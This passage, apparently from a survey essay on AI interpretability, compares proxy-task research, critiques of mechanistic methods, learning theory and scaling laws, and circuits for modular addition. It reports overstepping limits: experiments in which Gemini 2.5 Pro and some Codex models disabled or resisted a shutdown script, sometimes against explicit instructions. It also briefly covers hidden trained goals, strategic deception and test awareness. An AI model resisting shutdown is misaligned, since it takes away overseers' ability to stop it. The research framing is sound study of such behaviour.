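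The team learned more when it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected a probe built from a few readable features to be more robust than an ordinary probe, and so to work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. When the AI company Anthropic wanted to stop its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model from recognizing tests, autoencoders did no better than a steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse when all the text was in English.

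Autoencoders did much better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In one project, researchers studying why models make things up stumbled on features that showed whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. Autoencoders have also helped researchers discover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody expected, but that simple probes and steering vectors work better for detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind.

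The team therefore cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. It still considers them useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

This history is better evidence against reconstruction scores than against complete reverse-engineering. Gao is also dissatisfied with weak measures, and he wants to test explanations more strictly. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by what it can do on a task.

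### How a proxy task works

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, researchers may want to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. They can't experiment on those models, but they can find a current model that does this and try to suppress the behavior. The team calls the distant goal a "North Star" and judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to that goal.

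Once it has a task, the team tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems. The instructions warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

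This looks like self-preservation, so the researchers checked by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there without explaining anything about the weights or activations, but they had a good answer to whether this model was trying to preserve itself.

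Other projects start from curiosity. For these, the team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then finding a task that shows whether the discovery is real. Researchers who can't find one should usually move on.

### Tasks that test understanding

A proxy task can be a prediction that someone would be unlikely to get right without understanding the mechanism. For example, anyone predicting what the absolute-value network will do once its second neuron is removed will be wrong unless they know about the spare neuron.

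Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, made a prediction of this kind about reasoning models, which are language models with extra training in working through problems at length. They compared one with its base model, the version without that training:

1. They measured how much the two models disagreed about each next word in the reasoning model's text. The large disagreements were rare, and mostly came at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step.
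2. They let the base model continue from "Wait". It turned out to be decent at going back and correcting itself.
3. They guessed that the base model already had this skill and that the extra training had mainly taught it when to use it.
4. To test this, they had the base model write the text while the reasoning model only decided when to go back, which it signalled through a steering vector.

The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that the extra training did not mainly teach new skills, though it doesn't show how either model solves a problem.

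The team wants researchers to state such predictions in terms of behaviour. It is more impressed when a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail than when a feature has a plausible label and some causal effect.

Even a correct prediction can be weak evidence, because other methods may easily produce the same result. For example, many steering vectors would affect whether a model says "I don't know". The features for familiar people and things were more convincing because the search that found them did not depend on whether the model refused to answer.

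### Understanding as an ability

The DeepMind team's position is close to that of Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda and define understanding as an ability. But Sharkey and colleagues count a practical success as understanding only if it draws on knowledge of the mechanism, while the DeepMind team accepts the success either way. The team describes the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a use of the model's internals that isn't interpretability, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour with a "highly incomplete" idea of what was happening inside it.

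The team thinks that researchers should test understanding by what it lets them do, and that they often don't need much of it. Someone could accept the first claim and still find that most important tasks require a great deal of understanding.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the whole field to judge its work by the actions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that serve an aim outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. They rate it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested it. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" does badly on both. As one success, they cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn.

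Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. They argue that a method for steering a model should have to beat a well-chosen prompt or some extra training, and they cite a benchmark on which steering methods often fail to do so. Unlike the DeepMind team, they count improvements in performance as well as safety.

Their criteria still include faithfulness. If researchers claim to have found the component a model uses to compare items when it sorts a list, they should be able to intervene on it and reliably swap two particular items in the output. A false explanation would fail this test even if it happened to lead to a good decision, so their criteria don't entirely replace accuracy with usefulness.

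### Improving a score without learning anything

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The DeepMind team applies this to its own tasks. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the goal, and to change the task when they find one. This is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices the problem. That is hard with deception, because researchers need natural examples to discover what their detector misses, and they have trouble finding ones they can be confident are deception.

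Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), thinks the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen tasks. Interpretability research can be judged on understanding or on intervention, and Yogesh expects that a field that tries to reward both will end up rewarding only intervention, because changes in a metric are easy to see. Looking inside models also takes more resources than writing prompts, yet researchers who do it have to beat people who only write prompts. The lines of research that survive are then those that beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

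Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which a language model learns to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method explains nothing mechanistically and might also fail as a safety tool, because it could report thoughts the model never had.

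The example shows that a tool can look useful and still mislead, but it doesn't show that judging research by its uses caused the problem. Someone who wanted to rely on the descriptions would have a practical reason to check them. The DeepMind post, which came out months earlier, also answers part of the complaint by allowing tasks that test understanding. But it says that most safety-relevant contributions from work on current models are methods rather than insights, and that researchers must compare new methods with simple ones. Yogesh has a point, because a method that revealed a lot about a model but never outperformed prompting could struggle under that rule.

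### Discoveries that nobody planned

Commenting on the post, someone named Richard objected that thinking about impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have had even less chance of doing so if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar argument with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own and, using Murano glass, improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the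 moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks AI gives researchers a similar chance to find out what thinking is. He also thinks the most important reason to study networks is to help people keep understanding a world full of intelligent machines. On that view, human understanding is part of the goal as well as a means to safety.

Bau agreed with a reader who pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped the telescope would shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. The story also supports the DeepMind team's view more than it first appears to. When people used the telescope to spot ships, anyone could check the results, and this gave people a reason to trust it before Galileo used it to look at something they would argue about.

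The team says the objection might be right and that some of the field should do research driven purely by curiosity, but it thinks too many people already do, because they enjoy it. Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Another reply, apparently from Nanda, agreed that nothing was likely to "solve" AI safety but said incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau either, since they want the field to track which work is actionable without requiring all of it to be.

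Stories about Newton and Galileo can't show how many people should follow their curiosity, because they leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. A more awkward case for the team, from its own post, is the work of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which the team admires. The group uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in activation space that seemed to represent this character. They then set an objective task, testing whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to trick into breaking its rules.

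The post accepts that this project might have failed if it had started from proxy tasks. It argues that Lindsey's group can relax the rules because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. That may be true, but then the two-week limit is advice for researchers without those advantages, and is weak evidence of how discoveries happen in general.

### Whether success on today's models carries over

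Proxy tasks are useful only if today's models are enough like the ones people worry about. One commenter gave the example of prefilling, in which researchers begin a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how the model continues. This works well on current models, but the commenter expects it to fail on smarter ones that look out for it. The commenter would therefore test methods on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a property they expect in future systems, in this case awareness of prefilling.

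One of the post's authors replied that model organisms are fine for testing a specific prediction about future models, but that exploring them freely may reveal only quirks of how they were made. The author much prefers to use a real model when it provides a good proxy.

Some results don't carry over between existing models. After the team published its shutdown finding, the research organisation Palisade reported that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted being shut down, even when given the instruction that had always worked on Gemini. The team suspects that models trained heavily on programming treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but can't investigate without access to their internals.

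Gao has this kind of failure in mind when he says people need to know why a method works. The team replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current ones, and that much of what interpretability researchers find doesn't carry over anyway. Neither reply removes the need for explanations, although an explanation of why a steering vector works might only have to cover a small part of the network.

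### The team's position in 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged the assumption that partial understanding is the easier goal. He argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main job after all. As quoted by Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he also suggested that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explained neuron narrows down what the others could be doing. If he is right, isolating a single concept such as deception could be the harder way to study it.

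Nanda was not persuaded. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thought Cammarata's standard for a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that even if researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that their account is complete. For instance, a neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when another neuron is also active.

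These comments are about one essay, but they suggest that Nanda's position hasn't changed much since December 2025. If nobody can guarantee a complete understanding of a model, it makes sense to work on tasks that don't need one. This approach is little help to someone who has to show that a model contains no deception at all, but Nanda considers that goal too narrow to build the field around.

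## The view that a network is best understood as a whole

Nanda's team no longer tries to explain whole networks, but it still often looks inside them for the parts that matter to a task. Some researchers think that taking networks apart is the wrong way to start, even for limited purposes. They would start with a network's large-scale patterns or the training that produced it.

### Studying complex systems from the top down

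Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare neural networks to the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up the contributions of their neurons. The weather and the mind are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components have many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole behaves in ways that no small group of components does. Hendrycks and Hiscott think large models are complex systems too, and that the word "mechanistic" wrongly suggests clockwork. They would start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can also use to steer a model.

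*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an example where describing a network as a whole clearly works. The connections in a simulated network of 5,000 neurons confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe what all the neurons are doing at any moment. Listing all 5,000 activations would add almost nothing. But this network is linear, and its designers chose connections that made it simple. Nobody has described a language model's activity with so few numbers.

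A neural network may have no summary as good as temperature and pressure are for a gas. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that those quantities work so well because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories. Each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network are more like the cells, since they store the results of training.

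Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that how the components are organised is more informative than any component alone. That may be right, but people usually have to study the components to discover how they are organised. In the absolute-value network with a spare neuron, removing the second neuron changes nothing, and only someone who knows about both neurons can explain why.

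The essay's other evidence is a series of disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classification, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried another dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

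These are good reasons to distrust particular methods, but the essay's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to accept. It leaves out successes such as the case where sparse autoencoders helped researchers discover a goal that a model had been secretly trained to pursue.

### Whether a terabyte can fit in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more general argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can work only with an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

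Counting supports part of this view. A one-kilobyte paragraph is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 different explanations of that length. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible sets of weights. One-kilobyte paragraphs can therefore uniquely describe only a tiny fraction of those sets.

But training doesn't choose weights at random, and a large file can contain much less information than its size suggests. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Training sometimes finds a shorter description by itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly learns to handle new ones. Measures of its internal complexity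 typically fall when this happens, although it has as many weights as before.

Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. Even at that size, which is 200 kilobytes at two bytes per parameter, nobody could read the result. They expect networks with broader abilities to be even less compressible, because so much of what such networks learn is a record of a complicated world. Adults, for example, know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which they couldn't have worked out from a few principles.

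The compression argument therefore makes a short explanation of everything a language model does very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one thing the model does. Similarly, a reader can look up a number in a phone book even though the whole book can't be summarised in a paragraph.

Whether a network can be consulted in this way depends on whether its knowledge can be separated into parts. Sharkey and colleagues have tried to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. elsiejang1 explains the idea in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* with a model that knows the sky is blue. One component of the weights should hold that fact, and removing that component should make no difference on inputs unrelated to the sky's colour. In 2025 Sharkey did not think the methods were mature enough to show that this works in practice.

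Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a short explanation that a model is safe. It is just as serious for top-down descriptions, because a single direction that stands for honesty is also a tiny summary of a huge model and may fail on the same unusual inputs. The argument is much weaker against ARC, whose explanations can be very long because no person has to read them.

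### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording would study the short code that defines a network and how it learns. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines, and training then sets millions of weights. The code specifies an architecture, an objective (the quantity that training should reduce or increase) and a learning rule, which determines how the weights change. Students learn this in an ordinary course. People can also adapt the code to new problems, whereas the finished weights are of little use for anything except the original task.

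On this view, an explanation of a network consists of compact principles and a mass of data that nobody can compress. People can understand how the principles turn the data into a working network without holding the data in their heads. Lillicrap and Kording think the same may be true of brains, and they want neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules for growing a brain and learning with it may be far easier to describe than the connections that result.

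The recipe for training a network doesn't specify what each neuron will do, as the absolute-value network shows. Suppose someone trains a network on values of x and the right answers, adjusting the weights to reduce the average squared error. With different answers, the same code would produce a network that computes a different function, so no one could work out the function from the code alone. Someone who also had the data would expect an absolute value, at least for inputs like those in the data, but wouldn't know which neurons did what or whether any neuron was spare.

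Lillicrap and Kording make no numerical predictions. Their evidence is that other people can follow the recipes and get working systems. They also allow that someone may find a compact way to describe trained networks, or prove that there isn't one.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a mathematical account of how training turns data into a network. They call it "learning mechanics", because training moves a network's weights much as forces move an object through space. Researchers already know the equations of motion, which are the rules developers use for training. But billions of weights interact, so the theory deals mostly with aggregates, such as the average error, and leaves out most of the detail. Simon and colleagues compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world.

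One of these aggregates is sharpness, which measures how strongly the error curves in the direction where it curves most. To see why it matters, take a single weight w and suppose the error is ½kw², where k is the curvature. The slope is kw, so with a learning rate of η, each step of training changes w to

w − ηkw = (1 − ηk)w

Suppose η is 0.1. If k is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w changes sign each time but gets closer to zero. If k is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so w still changes sign but gets further from zero. The boundary is at k = 2/η, which here is 20.

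This suggests that training should fail if the sharpness goes above 2/η. In experiments on real networks that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists have since explained that it levels off because the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Their quantitative predictions of the path of the weights closely match experiments. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

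With the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider, and searching for it again at full size takes a lot of computation. By studying networks of infinite width, theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and the learning rate so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Developers can then find it with a narrow network and use it for a wide one. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

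### Forecasting the loss of a large model

The best-known predictions are about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A scaling law describes how the average falls as developers use more computation, more data or a larger network. For computation, a common form is

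L(C) = E + A/C^α

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is a floor that the loss never goes below, and researchers fit E, A and α to the results of small training runs. As an invented example, suppose E is 1.7, and the loss exceeds E by 1.0 after 10^18 operations, 0.8 after 10^19 and 0.64 after 10^20. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces this excess by a fifth. Three more tenfold increases would leave 0.64 × 0.8³, or about 0.33, so the forecast loss after 10^23 operations is 2.03.

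Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the developers' page for one of a series of openly released models, describes a real forecast of this kind. The developers used small models to forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens with a stated budget of 10^23 operations. They registered the forecast in advance and used 300 times less computation than the large run. They report that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

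Test scores are harder to forecast. Below about 10^21 operations, the models' scores stay close to chance even while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly. On a question with four options, the probability of the right answer might rise from 10% to 25% but remain below a wrong answer's 30%. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities, then converts them to scores using a curve fitted to other models.

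A scaling law is more like Kepler's laws of planetary motion than Newton's, because it describes a pattern without explaining it. Simon and colleagues say nobody knows why loss follows a power law, or how to predict the exponent α in general. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make progress on the case where the amount of data limits the model. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. A simple formula with no adjustable parameters turns these measurements into an exponent. The predicted exponents closely match those of models they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

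### Changing a model while it is still learning

People usually care less about a model's loss than about whether it is biased or repeats private information. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to forecast such properties too. They criticize developers for patching a model's faults only after it is finished. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to people's prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

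Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They don't think any of these abilities is enough for understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs without knowing what causes it, which is roughly the situation with most scaling laws.

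People who hold this view consider memorisation one of the more successful areas of research. Researchers guessed that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. The first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later ones with better methods confirmed the guess. Partly trained versions of a model also predict what the finished model will memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. If a model was starting to memorise sensitive text, its developers could change the data before training finished. But nobody can yet reliably predict which sequences a large model will memorise.

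Designing a network to behave as intended is further off. Suppose developers want an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same proportion of women as the profession itself. Matching that proportion in the training images isn't enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no existing training method produces the intended result.

### Good averages and faulty models

Someone can forecast a model's average loss correctly without knowing that the model has a dangerous flaw. Similarly, knowing the thermodynamic limit on an engine's efficiency doesn't help anyone find a misfire. Suppose a hidden fault in a model affects one token in a million and raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 10. The average loss goes up by 0.000008, and a forecasting error of 0.004 is 500 times larger. Scheming might not raise a model's loss at all.

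One answer is to average over smaller groups of examples. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which a smooth loss curve hid sudden improvements in particular skills until researchers separated the loss by type of example. The same approach could expose a fault, but only if someone knew which examples to separate.

If researchers knew which training conditions lead to deception, they might also be able to prevent it by avoiding those conditions, instead of searching every finished model for it. This would be very valuable, but the difficulty with the image generator suggests it is a long way off. Near the point where an ability emerges, random differences between training runs can also lead to models that generalise in quite different ways, so a theory of the average run would at best give the odds of how a particular run will turn out.

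This objection is less of a problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the patterns of activity they study belong to a particular model, though they still need to know which property to look for. Simon and colleagues largely accept the objection. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and think people will need to study networks at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and research on capabilities and goals to psychology.

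### How research on training and on components can help each other

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Researchers found that they form abruptly early in training, as models get better at learning from examples in their prompts, which suggests that the heads contribute to that ability. Later research found that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised the task in their weights, so someone who examined only the finished model could easily underestimate what the heads had done earlier.

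Researchers can also use training to test what a mechanism causes. In one experiment, language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure and then got much better at grammar. By changing when the representation formed, the researchers confirmed that it led to the improvement.

A component's training history sometimes shows that it matters less than it seems to. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object. Researchers found that these neurons harmed performance, even though they seem ideal for explaining the network. Later work explained them as leftovers from early training.

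Simon and colleagues hope that theory can also test assumptions behind research on components, such as that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that only a few features matter for any one input. A good theory would show when training produces such features. Research on components, in turn, gives theorists specific things to explain. They have already worked on induction heads and on why networks learn to do some kinds of arithmetic with waves.

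Research on components can even lead to the large-scale patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A commenter on their essay had trained a small Llama model further on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and studied it with sparse autoencoders. Of 15 features that came from this extra training, 13 had hardly any effect when the commenter's team removed them. The team then found five groups of features that tended to be active together. Three of these groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.

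## How much of real networks has been explained, and whether explanations are unique

The four views depend partly on how much of a trained network researchers have explained. The fullest explanations are of small networks that do arithmetic, and even there researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks use. In larger models, they have explained only particular behaviours, and only partly.

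### Adding numbers on a dial

The best-known success is the explanation of a network that does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and dividing 14 by 12 leaves 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113 instead of 12. Their main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, and much later abruptly became almost perfect on the rest. The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the weights, and others later named it the Clock.

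The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network can't simply add the angles, though, because it stores each one as a point on a circle, given by a cosine and a sine. To get the point for the sum, it needs two identities from school trigonometry. If w is the angle for one step, then

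cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 9 the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. On the 12-hour dial, the right answer scores 1 and an answer one hour off scores 0.87. With 113 numbers on the dial, the nearest wrong answer would score about 0.998, which leaves little margin for error.

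The network separates the right answer more clearly from the others by using several dials that put the numbers in different orders. Suppose a second dial moves 150 degrees for each hour. An answer that is one hour off scores −0.87 on this dial, which cancels its 0.87 on the first. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and every other answer at most 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five dials, each with its own frequency.

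The researchers tested this explanation by changing the network. The loss got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed waves of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the fitted waves raised an already tiny loss by only 3%.

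Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and for most purposes this seems fair. But 79 neurons didn't fit the description well, and the formula left 5% of the variation unexplained. The loss also fell when they removed what they couldn't explain, so the unexplained parts must have been affecting the outputs. Their explanation therefore describes a network that performs slightly better than the one they trained.

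### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, and another had its attention held constant so that it weighted both numbers equally. The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, and attention provides a way to do this. The network with constant attention couldn't use attention to multiply, but it still got every sum right.

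Zhong and colleagues think the network used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the dial. On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 all come to 2, and their midpoints are all on the line through one o'clock and seven o'clock. The midpoint for 9 + 5 is halfway from the centre to seven o'clock, the one for 8 + 6 is further out in the same direction, and the one for 1 + 1 is on the rim at one o'clock. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

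Both ends of a line have to lead to the same answer. Doubling the angle does this, since one o'clock is at 30 degrees, seven o'clock is at 210, and doubling them gives 60 and 420, which are the same direction. The network can approximate the doubling with

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at 0 and 45 degrees, but at 30 degrees they are 0.37 and 0.5. The left side needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute, as in the example network.

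Unlike the Clock, the Pizza can't add two numbers that are opposite each other if it has only one dial. The midpoint of 10 and 4, for example, is the centre, which is on every line. More generally, the score for the right answer is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4. A network can get around this by using several dials, because numbers that are opposite on one dial will usually not be opposite on another.

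This weakness let the researchers tell the algorithms apart. The score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. The researchers measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means distance matters a lot. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared how the output responds to a slight change in each number's position on the dial. A Pizza network averages the two positions, so moving either one has the same effect. In a Clock network, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The two responses were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the network with ordinary attention.

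Finally, they restricted the constant-attention network to one dial at a time. Its accuracy fell to about 33%, and it failed on exactly the pairs whose distance the Pizza algorithm handles badly. With one dial isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, 75% might have looked like a decent result for the Clock.

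The two algorithms don't cover everything these networks learned. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, they found networks that may combine both. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to analyse. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left working out those networks' algorithms to later work.

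### Whether they are really two algorithms

If two nearly identical networks can learn different ways to do such a simple task, explaining one network may not help much in understanding another. Researchers at McGill University and elsewhere have since argued that the Clock and the Pizza are much more alike than they seemed.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats Clock and Pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone recover a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. The dials in a network do something similar but less exact. Each one favours a group of answers near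 the right one in that dial's order, and only the right answer is in every group. The number of dials grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by many of the same people, re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The researchers took all the neurons with the same frequency, rather than one neuron at a time, and plotted what they received for every pair of numbers. The pairs should lie around the rim of a circle in a Clock and fill in the inside in a Pizza. In both networks, they filled in the inside. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result, and the researchers concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

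Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59 in their experiments, so they did not re-examine the original network, which added modulo 113. They also found large differences between the outputs of the two networks, so the networks can't be doing exactly the same thing. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on the level of description.

Most of what Nanda and colleagues found is true on either account. Networks put the numbers on circles, use a few frequencies, and add up scores that are highest for the right answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across many studies of modular addition. The dispute is about the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers, and that step is a large part of what someone would want to know about how a network adds. Researchers still write about it as though it were settled.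 *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which appeared six months after the paper that denied that the Clock occurs, calls modular addition fully reverse-engineered and describes the algorithm as a combination of rotations.

That paper is an encouraging example, because it explains networks that had seemed much harder to understand. These networks multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier researchers had looked for dials in them and found every frequency at once, which suggested a messy algorithm, but they had put the numbers in the wrong order. If the fixed number is 7, the powers of 3 leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat, so the numbers can go around a dial in that order, at positions 0 to 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their positions, 2 and 3, to get position 5. The number there is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided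 by 7. When the numbers are ordered this way, only a few frequencies appear, and the network can be seen to multiply by adding positions on a dial.

A network can look unintelligible because people describe it in the wrong terms, and an explanation that looks good can turn out to be wrong. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group proposed a generalised version of the Clock to explain networks trained to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). Another group trained networks under identical conditions and found that they used a different mechanism.

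### A circuit that chooses between two names

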